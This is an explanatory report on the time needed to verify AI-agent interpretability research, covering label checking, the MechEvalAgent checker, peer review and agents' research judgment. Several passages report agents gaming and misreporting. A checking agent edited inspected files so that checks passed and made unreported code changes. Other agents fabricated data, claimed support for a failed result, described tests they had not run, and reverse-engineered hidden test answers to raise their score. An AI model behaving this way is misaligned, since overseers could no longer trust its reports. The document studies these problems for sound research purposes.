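Checking a sample lets the team estimate how many labels are wrong, but not which of the unchecked ones. If 115 of 360 turn out to be wrong, the team can correct those 115, but about 32% of the remaining 16,024 are probably wrong too, which is more than 5,000 labels. Automatic scores are only a limited help in finding them. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by score alone, their rule put 58% of the features with no clear pattern in the well-explained group.

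These figures also give a rough estimate of the checking time in the illustrative 100-hour study, where automatic labeling of 500 features cut the total to 75.25 hours. Checking every label at 50 seconds each adds about 7 hours. If 32% are wrong, rewriting those by hand at three minutes each adds another 8. The study then takes about 90 hours, and the speedup falls from 1.33 to 1.11. At two minutes per check, the total is about 100 hours and the gain disappears. The study hours are invented, but the checking times and the error rate come from real measurements.

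### When every label needs a check

Researchers should check every label that their conclusion depends on. If a circuit is explained through five features, there is an 85% chance that at least one label is wrong, and checking all five takes only about ten minutes at the slower pace. A developer who plans to monitor a model through a feature labeled "deception" should check that label too. Important or borderline cases may need more than one person, since the three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed only moderately to substantially.

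Checking a random sample of labels can be enough if the conclusion is about the whole collection of features. For example, a researcher can use the checked sample to estimate what share of the features in a layer concern computer code, without finding every wrong label.

Rough labels are good enough for finding a few features to study more closely. If a search of 16,384 labels for "Portuguese" returns 20 features, checking those takes about 40 minutes, and the other labels can stay unchecked because the study doesn't use them. Labels can also just help the reader. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, labels a few features to make its tables easier to follow and calls the labels "brief interpretability anchors".

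A search by label can still miss features, because a Portuguese feature with a bad label will not be among the 20 results. Checking the search results is therefore not enough to show that a model has no feature for some concept. It is safer to run texts with and without the concept through the model and compare which features become active, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does when it looks for features.

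## Who checks an AI-run study, and how long does it take?

A person can check a feature label in a minute or two. Checking a whole study takes longer, because it has a plan, code, data, results and a conclusion, and a mistake in any of them can make the conclusion wrong.

In his November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago said that general-purpose agents such as Claude Code could already look for a circuit in a model when told to. He said the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it. He argued that automation would not advance interpretability unless researchers also automated some of the checking.

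Tan was giving a position talk about unfinished work and had no figures on how long checking takes. His group published some figures three months later.

### Thirty studies checked by hand

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, collected 30 interpretability studies in three sets of ten:

- Replications, in which an agent received the goal and hypothesis of a published study and had to test the hypothesis itself. One of them was the circuit for Mary and John.
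- Open questions, in which an agent received only a broad question, such as how a model represents sarcasm.
- Human-written studies, with the code that the researchers had published.

The agents had to submit their plan, code, data and report, along with a guide to the code. Checkers then answered a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. Some were about coherence, such as whether the conclusion matches the results and whether the code carries out the plan. Others were about reproducibility, meaning whether the code runs and whether a repeat gives the same numbers to within 5%. The rest were about generalizability, such as whether the finding holds in at least one other model.

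Three of the authors acted as human judges. Each study was checked by only one of them, so the results don't show how often two people would have agreed. The judges and an automated checker called MechEvalAgent used the same questions, and both had to rerun the experiments.

| Type of study | Average human time | Typical time for MechEvalAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Replications by an agent | 1.0 hours | Under 30 minutes |
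| Open questions studied by an agent | 2.3 hours | Under 30 minutes |
| Human-written studies | 3.35 hours | About 1 hour |

The human average over all 30 was 2.2 hours. For the 20 studies that agents had carried out, it was about 1.65 hours.

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one of MechEvalAgent's reproducibility checks, and 80% failed at least one of its coherence checks. These rates overstate the problems, partly because Bai and colleagues ran the automated checks three times and counted a failure in any run. Many of the failures were also ordinary crashes that the research agent fixed in its next piece of code. Human-written studies passed 79% of the checks, only slightly more than the 75% to 76% for agent-run studies. The clearest difference was in statistics. Six of the ten human-written studies gave error bars or significance tests for their main results, but none of the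 agents' studies did.

One of the serious failures came in the replication of the Mary and John study, where the agent selected a circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name it preserved. The circuit that people found in 2022 preserved 87%, while the agent's preserved −4.2%, meaning it slightly favored the wrong name on average. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating what it had learned about the published study in training.

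A careful reader could catch that mistake without running anything, because the number was in the agent's own results. Other mistakes showed up only when someone repeated the work. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the agent tested its circuit on just the first 20 examples and didn't say so. It reported a correlation of 0.66, while a rerun on all the examples gave 0.72. The true result was better, but the report still described a test that the agent had not done, and the human judge missed this.

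In support of Tan's claim, this shows that agents' studies need checking and that the checking takes hours. When people did all the research, two or three hours of checking was little compared with the weeks or months a study could take. If an agent does the study unattended, those hours may be most of the time people spend on it. A full review would take longer, since the checklist doesn't cover whether the finding is new or important.

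But Bai and colleagues did not measure how many studies a group could finish with more or less checking, so they did not show that checking is the bottleneck. Whether it is depends on how fast the agents produce studies.

### A queue of unchecked studies

Suppose that one person has 10 hours a week for checking, and agents produce 20 studies a week. Both numbers are invented, but the checking time is the measured average of 2.2 hours:

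studies checked per week = 10 / 2.2 ≈ 4.5

The backlog grows by about 15.5 studies a week. If each check takes 1.65 hours, the shorter average for agent-run studies, the person checks six a week and the backlog grows by 14.

After ten weeks at the slower rate, 155 studies are waiting. Even if the agents stopped, the person would need 34 weeks to clear them. Checking is clearly the bottleneck in this example. If the agents became twice as fast, they would produce 40 studies a week, but the person would still check only 4.5. Halving the time it takes to check each study would double that number to nine. Keeping up with the original 20 studies a week would take 44 hours of checking a week, slightly more than one full-time expert could do.

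Goodfire, which uses agents in its own interpretability research, calls human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents in its 2025 post *You and Your Research Agent*. The company gives no measurements, but it distinguishes two kinds of backlog. If agents write software faster than people can understand it, people eventually can't change the software without the agents, which Goodfire calls deep validation debt. Unread experiments are a shallower debt, because researchers can pursue related questions without them.

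A group can therefore leave much of the queue unread. It might also assign several agents to the same question, as Goodfire recommends, and treat agreement between them as a replication. If the 20 studies are five attempts at each of four questions, checking one study per question takes less than nine hours. Leaving a result unchecked becomes riskier once someone builds a new study on it.

Picking only the most impressive studies from the queue is also risky, because a result may look impressive when something has gone wrong. Goodfire found that its agents were biased toward optimism. They sometimes made up data when a bug blocked the real experiment, presented weak results as meaningful, or accepted 100% accuracy without suspecting an error.

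### Can an agent do the checking?

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and divides the checklist among several agents. One of them repeats the experiments from the plan and code without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the answers. Another then compares the two sets of results.

The human judges found 87 problems in the 30 studies. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, or 77%. It also reported 51 problems that the judges had not found.

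These numbers allow a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose that MechEvalAgent was equally good at finding the problems that people had noticed and those they hadn't. Its total of 118 would then be 77% of all the problems:

118 / 0.77 ≈ 153

The human judges and the agent together found 138 problems, which leaves about 15 that neither found. By this estimate, the human judges found only 57% of the problems. The real number of undetected problems is probably higher, because both are likely to miss a subtle mistake.

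Some of the 51 extra problems were differences of interpretation. For example, when a research agent copied code to use it on new inputs, MechEvalAgent called the copy redundant and the judges usually did not. Other problems were serious. In a study of how a model handles unanswerable questions, MechEvalAgent noted that removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model, while the human judge had written only that the justification was insufficient.

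The 20 problems that only people found tended to be about the scope or meaning of a result. In one study of multilingual instructions, the research agent reported +0.13 as a neuron's support for the whole task. A judge noticed that the figure came from the translation part alone.

MechEvalAgent needed to run the code to check a study well. When it could, it agreed with the judges on more than 80% of the questions. Bai and colleagues also tested a version that read only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the judges averaged about 45%, and both gave failing marks to too many studies.

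In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to inspect so that a check would pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes changed its copy of the code without reporting it, or ran only selected parts. Stricter instructions nearly stopped the editing, and the researchers also restricted the agent's access to files and tracked every change. They also noticed that it tended to avoid negative verdicts when a question was ambiguous.

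Bai and colleagues timed people and the agent separately, but they did not time a person who had access to the agent's findings. Their study therefore doesn't show how many human hours such an agent saves, because the saving depends on what a person does with those findings.

If the person accepts the agent's verdict, checking takes almost no human time, but 23% of the problems a person would have found are missed. If the person also does the full check, the team finds more problems but saves no time. A compromise is for the person to check only the problems the agent reports, which came to about four per study. At an assumed ten minutes each, that takes 40 minutes per study, so the person in the queue example could handle 15 studies a week. That is far more than 4.5 but still fewer than 20, and nobody would be looking for the problems the agent missed.

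### What can a checker compare an explanation with?

Rerunning the code can confirm that a result is real but not that the explanation built on it is right, so a checker needs something else to compare the explanation with.

Even rerunning a study is often difficult for outsiders. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems, mostly for AI research in general. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

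#### Published answers

One way to check an agent's work is to give it a question that people have already answered and compare the answers. Haklay and colleagues did this for six published circuit studies. They told their agent which components belonged to each circuit and asked it to work out what each component did. A second model, GPT-5, then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

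The agent was competitive with the human researchers, though it rarely matched them completely. It did no better than a one-pass tool. But closer inspection showed that the comparison was unreliable.

Some of the published answers were doubtful, like the label on the "previous-token head". In another study, on how a model tracks which object is in which box, both the agent and the one-pass tool found heads that did not consistently behave as the paper described. An agent that describes such a head correctly loses points for disagreeing with the paper.

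The agent might also have memorized the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized the circuit. Claude's memorization would have been easy to miss, because the model did not mention recognizing the task during the analysis and mostly avoided the paper's terms.

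To find out whether the agent was using its measurements at all, they gradually replaced them with scrambled ones:

measurement shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The agent's accuracy fell sharply once α rose above 0.7. An agent that relied entirely on memory would do equally well at any value of α, so the measurements did matter. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly fell, but the experiment can't show whether this was because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

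#### Swapping parts that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. Explanations of circuits usually put heads into groups that do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. The test works as follows:

1. Take two heads and swap the weights that determine which words each one draws information from. Measure how much the model's predictions for the next word change, over 40 example sentences.
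2. Undo this, swap the weights that determine what information each head passes on, and measure the change again.
3. Average the two changes. The result is the distance between the two heads.
4. Repeat this for every pair, and compare the distances within groups to the distances between groups.

The comparison in the last step uses a standard measure called the silhouette score. For each head it is

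s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the head fits its group well. A negative score means that it is closer to another group. The table gives the average scores for the five tasks that they tested this way.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Research agent | One-pass tool |
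|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored better than random ones on every task, as they should if the test is sound. But they scored no higher than 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged close to zero. In four of the five tasks, groupings with better swap scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was Pythia-160M, the model with the doubtful previous-token head, so an error in the published answer could partly explain that result.

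A test like this replaces human time with computing time. The 18 heads analyzed in GPT-2 small form 153 pairs, so making two swaps per pair on each of 40 sentences takes about 12,000 runs of a small model, which nobody has to supervise. The test checks only the groups, so four heads that belong together could all have the same wrong description and still score well. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

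#### Predictions and planted answers

An explanation should also help people predict what a model will do in cases they have not examined. Barez and colleagues point out that an agent can make such predictions by studying only the model's behavior. They also report that current tools for looking inside models have not clearly improved how well interpretability agents perform. A correct prediction is therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful, but weak evidence that it correctly describes the model's internal workings.

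Researchers can also create a problem whose answer they know. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends tasks that give clear feedback, such as finding a goal that researchers have planted in a model. The checker then only has to compare the agent's answer with the planted goal. In a related talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that researchers fool themselves very easily without an objective task. A newly planted goal also can't be in the agent's training data. But it may be easier to find than a goal that arose in ordinary training.

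### Who checks the checker?

If one agent checks another's work, somebody has to know whether the checking agent is reliable. A third agent could check it, but then the same question arises about the third. Tan said that his group did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent, and *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an early account of the system, lists this among the unsolved problems.

A checker may not need to be perfect if people know how often it is wrong. The comparison with human judges was a first attempt to measure this, and it took about 66 hours of human work, at 2.2 hours per study. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the problems the judges found. With a sample of 87 problems, the true rate is probably between about 67% and 85%, though the range is wider if MechEvalAgent tends to miss several problems in the same study. Once people know the error rate, they can check only a sample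 of the studies. In the queue example, checking two of the 20 studies each week would take 4.4 of the person's 10 hours.

This keeps the human work manageable. As with sampling labels, though, the team learns how often the checker fails but not which of the other 18 studies it got wrong. The team also has to repeat the measurement when the model behind the checker changes. And the human standard was poor, since the judges overlooked dozens of problems. A team could get a better standard by planting known mistakes in sound studies and counting how many the checker finds.

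Another answer is to use several checkers that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. In an example from Goodfire, GPT-5 read a record of Claude Sonnet 4's work and spotted an error in the experiment code. In a larger comparison, Wang and colleagues, who developed Mechanist, had three AI systems try to reproduce the claims of 16 interpretability papers. Three human experts and two AI models then scored the 48 attempts for reliability.

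Human experts and AI judges all ranked Mechanist first overall, but the experts saw larger differences between the systems. They put Mechanist ahead in all nine research topics, while the AI judges put it ahead in only five. Wang and colleagues think the experts were more sensitive to subtle errors in method. If so, AI judges may be good enough to choose between two research systems but could still approve an individual study with a subtle flaw.

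The chain of checkers can also end in a proof, a test or an experiment rather than an opinion. Ding and colleagues rank ways of checking a result by strength. Formal proofs, which a simple, reliable program can verify, come first. Tests that a computer can run and physical experiments come next, and human judgment and a model's opinion are near the bottom. In mathematics the chain can be very short, because nobody needs to trust the agent that wrote a proof if a proof checker accepts it.

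#### Is interpretability unusually easy to verify?

Tan calls interpretability a dream problem for research agents. The experiments run entirely on computers, good tools already exist, and many claims are about causes. If an agent claims that an attention head copies names, another agent can switch the head off and see whether the copying stops. A biologist might need weeks in a laboratory to test a similar claim about a cell.

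People may even be able to score a method without reading its explanations. Suppose one agent develops a method for analyzing models, and a second agent uses it to predict something that is hard to work out but easy to confirm, such as which extra training examples would improve a model most. The second agent does the task with and without the method. If the method makes the second agent's predictions faster or more accurate on tasks the first agent never saw, the method is useful. People would have to design the tasks but not judge every result.

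Goodfire is less optimistic. A coding agent can keep working until its code passes a set of tests. Research has no equivalent, so an agent can't easily tell when an experiment is finished, when to accept that nothing was found, or when a result is too good to be true.

Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different parts of the work. Software can test whether switching off a head has the predicted effect, but it can't yet determine whether a set of such tests justifies the overall conclusion. Scoring by prediction also works only for behavior that can be confirmed quickly. A developer who worries that a model would pursue a hidden goal over many months can't quickly test for that. Using a model's opinion as the score instead would encourage agents to aim for high scores from that model, as the labeling agent did once it could see its scores.

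Interpretability is therefore a good field in which to automate checks of code, numbers and individual causal claims. Deciding what overall conclusion these support is harder, and an AI that checked that conclusion would still need to be checked itself.

### What happened to code review at Anthropic

Software companies have already faced a similar problem on a larger scale. In a 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that human code review had become a new bottleneck because its staff were producing much more code, most of it written by AI. The company called this a sign of Amdahl's law. This evidence is about AI development, not interpretability.

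Anthropic responded with an automated reviewer, which it began to sell in March 2026. Several agents look for bugs in a proposed change, test their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A person still has to approve each change.

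These figures come from the company that sells the tool, and they measure how much the reviewer finds, not the time engineers spent on review before and after. More comments also mean more work for whoever responds to them, although fixing a bug early usually takes less effort than fixing it later.

An automated reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss many bugs. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, it estimated that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. This is a hard test because the company's engineers had already missed all of these bugs. Still, the reviewer would have missed about two thirds of them too, which is a reason to keep people involved.

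Anthropic could make this estimate because serious bugs eventually cause visible failures. A wrong explanation of a circuit causes no such failure and can stay in the literature for years until somebody happens to test it. Interpretability teams therefore get much less feedback on what their checkers miss.

### More papers for peer reviewers

After a team checks its own work, journals and conferences send the paper to other researchers, who usually review it without pay. If AI shortens the time it takes to write a paper, teams can submit more papers, and these outside reviewers will have more to check. No separate figures are available for interpretability, but many interpretability papers go to the large AI conferences.

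The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The conference tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell. In a social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027, another large AI conference, at 60,000, though this is not an official count.

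AI is not the only reason submissions have risen. Bai and colleagues note that NeurIPS submissions rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and for much of that period AI could not write a usable paper. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that 25% to 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, but he found a smaller change in submissions to conferences and journals.

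Reviewers mostly read papers and seldom run the code. Checking the code behind a human-written interpretability study takes 3.35 hours on average. ICML 2026 had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). If one reviewer spent 3.35 hours checking the code behind each paper, the total would be about 80,000 hours, or 4.7 hours per reviewer, on top of the reading. This is a rough estimate, since other kinds of paper may take more or less time.

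Some reviewers already use AI to help, with or without permission. ICML told some reviewers not to use language models and allowed others limited use. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used one anyway. Dudík found that the policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, but reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where the rules allowed limited use.

Conferences are also beginning to provide AI checks. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, plans to send authors an AI review along with the human ones, according to its 2027 *Call for Papers*. ICLR (2026) let authors use a Google tool to check their papers for mistakes before submitting to its 2027 conference. When ICML offered the tool earlier, 31% of survey respondents with experimental results said it had led them to run new experiments. This moves some of the checking to the authors, who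 know the work best. But at ICLR only the authors see the feedback, so reviewers can't tell what the tool has already checked.

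## Can AI also choose the hypotheses, run the experiments and read the results?

AI agents can run most experiments that someone describes to them. Given a clear goal and a score to aim for, the best ones choose experiments at least as well as human experts. Agents are weaker at deciding which questions are worth studying, and in interpretability they often misread their own measurements. Human judgment therefore still limits some parts of a study.

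Running the experiments is now the easiest of the three steps. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 follow-up experiments, each small enough to fit into 45 minutes on one processor. Other agents then carried out 412 of them, typically in about 12 minutes each, and rarely came close to the time limit.

### Choosing a question

Researchers call the ability to pick promising questions and experiments "research taste". *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it by comparing AI proposals with what people went on to study. Agents were given the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A language model then separately compared parts of the proposals, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, with papers published in the same areas in 2026.

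Zhong and colleagues used how closely the 2026 papers matched one another as the human baseline, because human papers overlap only partly. The agents reached about 18% of that level. They often identified problems that researchers also worked on, but much less often the same concrete approaches. Making 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that match no published paper might be good ideas that everyone missed. They asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the unmatched proposals got the worst ratings. The comparison somewhat favors people, because a published paper describes an idea its authors have already tried and refined. Several of the models were also small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the four areas was interpretability.

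Models also have trouble judging proposals that are already written. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points because there are so few pairs. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with each other.

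AI companies seem to have left this decision to people. Kanke cites a report in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading labs relied on agents to set research agendas. The report covered February and March 2026, so practice may have changed since.

### Choosing the next experiment

During a study, researchers constantly decide what to try next. Anthropic tested its models on such decisions, using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. The problems were open-ended, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. A model received only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A second model, which had access to the session's outcome, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's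 choice.

Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, won 64% of these comparisons. But Anthropic had picked the moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of winning. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time.

Neither percentage shows how often a model would beat a researcher over a whole project. Suppose that a share q of all decisions are like those in the first set and the rest are like those in the second:

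model's overall win rate = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If 20% of researchers' decisions are bad, the model wins about 29% of the time. For the model to win half the time, 68% of their decisions would have to be bad. These figures are rough because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

The selection matters less for comparing models, because they all faced the same 129 moments. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, so the rise to 64% is some evidence of progress, although each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The judge also knew the result of the researcher's choice but had to guess the result of the model's suggestion, because nobody carried it out.

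Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did have the chosen experiments carried out. They gave models and human experts eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, and 40 hours on a powerful processor for each attempt. The model or person designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. The main measure was:

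compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt at each problem. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

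This success depends partly on having a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, and no experts attempted this version, so they might have done worse without a score too. Still, most interpretability research is more like the version without a score.

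Ranking ideas before any results are in is harder still. In Kanke's study, each agent ranked its five proposals before anyone ran them. Its top choice was the one AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the proposal the agent had written first worked about as well. All the ratings came from AI models, and no people did the same task for comparison.

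Some developers now treat choosing which experiments to run as a separate problem. An agent can propose far more experiments than it can run, so *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a dedicated model that selects among several new experiments based on the record of earlier ones.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

SAEScientist-Bench, a September 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues, tests these abilities on an interpretability task. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or weather forecasts, and must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The agent writes its own test texts, and a tool either lists the features that respond most strongly to them or measures specific features the agent names. The agent can repeat this as often as it likes within an hour before submitting one feature.

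Tan and colleagues ran ten agent set-ups three times on each of 20 tasks. They compared each submitted feature with an expert reference, which came from Neuronpedia's published settings or from a standard selection procedure. Each feature received three scores.

- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is. For each text that expresses the concept, the benchmark puts all the features in order of how strongly they respond. If the submitted feature's average position is r and the reference's is r₀, the score is 100 × 2r₀ / (r + r₀). Equal positions give 100, and a feature far down the list gets close to zero.
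- **Activation** measures how well the feature tells the concept apart from other things, such as Portuguese from Spanish or from English texts about Portugal. The score is 100 × (2A − 1), where A is the chance that a text expressing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a text that does not. Perfect separation gives 100, and guessing gives zero.
- **Steering** measures whether the feature changes what the model writes. The benchmark adds the feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it answers 20 instructions. GPT-4o then rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the answers. The score is the increase over the unmodified model, or over a change of the same size in a random direction if that rates higher, as a percentage of four points.

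The overall score is the average of the three. The table shows four of the ten set-ups, including the best and the worst.

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

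Agents came close to the reference at telling concepts apart. Kimi K3's Activation score of 92.91 means its features ordered about 96% of text pairs correctly, compared with more than 99% for the reference. But on Steering, even the best agent, Grok 4.6, scored a little over half as much as the reference.

Agents could not try steering during the search and had to choose a feature from its activations alone, so the steering gap does not show that they are bad at steering. The reference also had an advantage, because Tan and colleagues had used the evaluation texts to select most of the reference features. Even so, the reference scored 39 on Steering for real estate listings, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94. But those two features made a third to a half of the model's answers incoherent or badly repetitive.

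The misread measurements are a clearer sign of poor judgment, because the agents already had the evidence they needed. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). The feature had no steering effect, and the attempt scored 13.9 overall.

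Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature that responds to clinical symptoms. It tested its candidate on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, and the feature still responded strongly, at 70.25. The agent called this response negligible in its report and submitted the feature, which probably responds to the format of medical records.

Agents can also read results correctly. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a cat feature, one candidate responded to sentences about cats at 32.92, but also to "Copycat killer" at 44.00 and to "Catalytic converter" at 24.54. The agent concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and rejected it. But someone relying on an agent can't assume that it will read a result correctly just because it designed a good test.

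In 21 of its 60 searches, Claude Sonnet 5 had the reference feature among its results but neither tested it directly nor chose it. Writing more tests did not guarantee a better answer. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 test texts per search and scored 57.28 overall, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first.

Jaffe and Sherburn saw a related weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Mistaking random variation for a real effect wastes some computing time on a scored task, but it can lead to a false conclusion in an interpretability study.

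### Research with a fixed score

Agents have had their most impressive results where people had already decided what counts as success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

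share recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and shared their findings with each other. In five days they recovered 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Two researchers who spent seven days tuning four existing methods recovered 23%.

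People chose the problem, built the score and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Those undirected agents still recovered almost three times as much as the two researchers had.

The methods transferred unevenly to other settings. The best one, developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap on math but only 47% on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They made only one attempt, with a simple setup, so a better version might work.

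People also had to catch the agents gaming the score. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which also takes judgment.

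*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides further evidence that agents can supply their own ideas on scored problems. Agents looked for training methods that would reduce faults such as deception in small models. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven. The comparison was uneven, since the agents could test and revise about 150 methods while the human researchers never saw a result. But Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

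A fixed score makes research easier because an agent can tell whether an idea works without interpreting the result. The agent can also try many ideas and keep the best, which Anthropic suggests might make up for poor judgment. The company says it chose this problem because, unlike most alignment problems, it has a single objective measure.

Most interpretability questions have no single measure of success. Partial measures can disagree. For example, a feature may separate texts perfectly but hardly affect what the model writes. Someone then has to decide which measure matters for the question.

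Without a reliable score, trying many ideas also creates a lot of checking. Suppose, using made-up rates, that one in four of an expert's ideas leads to a sound finding, but only one in 20 of an agent's. Checking an agent-run study took 1.65 hours on average. If people check every result at that rate, they spend 6.6 hours per sound finding with the expert's ideas and 33 hours with the agent's. With an automatic score, the agent's extra failures would use only computing time.

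Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. They warn that automating it could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

### Will judgment remain a human bottleneck?

Research judgment has not reliably improved along with other abilities. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at general agent tasks, did little better than chance at judging safety proposals. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the newer ones did.

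The models may also lack originality. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. But the human experts' submissions had no such component either, so the problems may not have required a new idea.

Anthropic also describes the opposite view, that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. Jaffe and Sherburn provide the best support for this view. They found that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

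There is also some reason to expect agents to get better at interpretability. Tan and colleagues found that stronger models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between agents' overall scores and a general ranking of AI models. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, and newer agents may already misread fewer measurements.

Anthropic argues that research could speed up a great deal even if AI never acquires good taste, because people could spend most of their time setting directions, a small part of the work. By Amdahl's law, research could speed up at most 20-fold if human judgment takes 5% of the work. If it takes half, as Nanda's estimate suggests, the limit is 2-fold.

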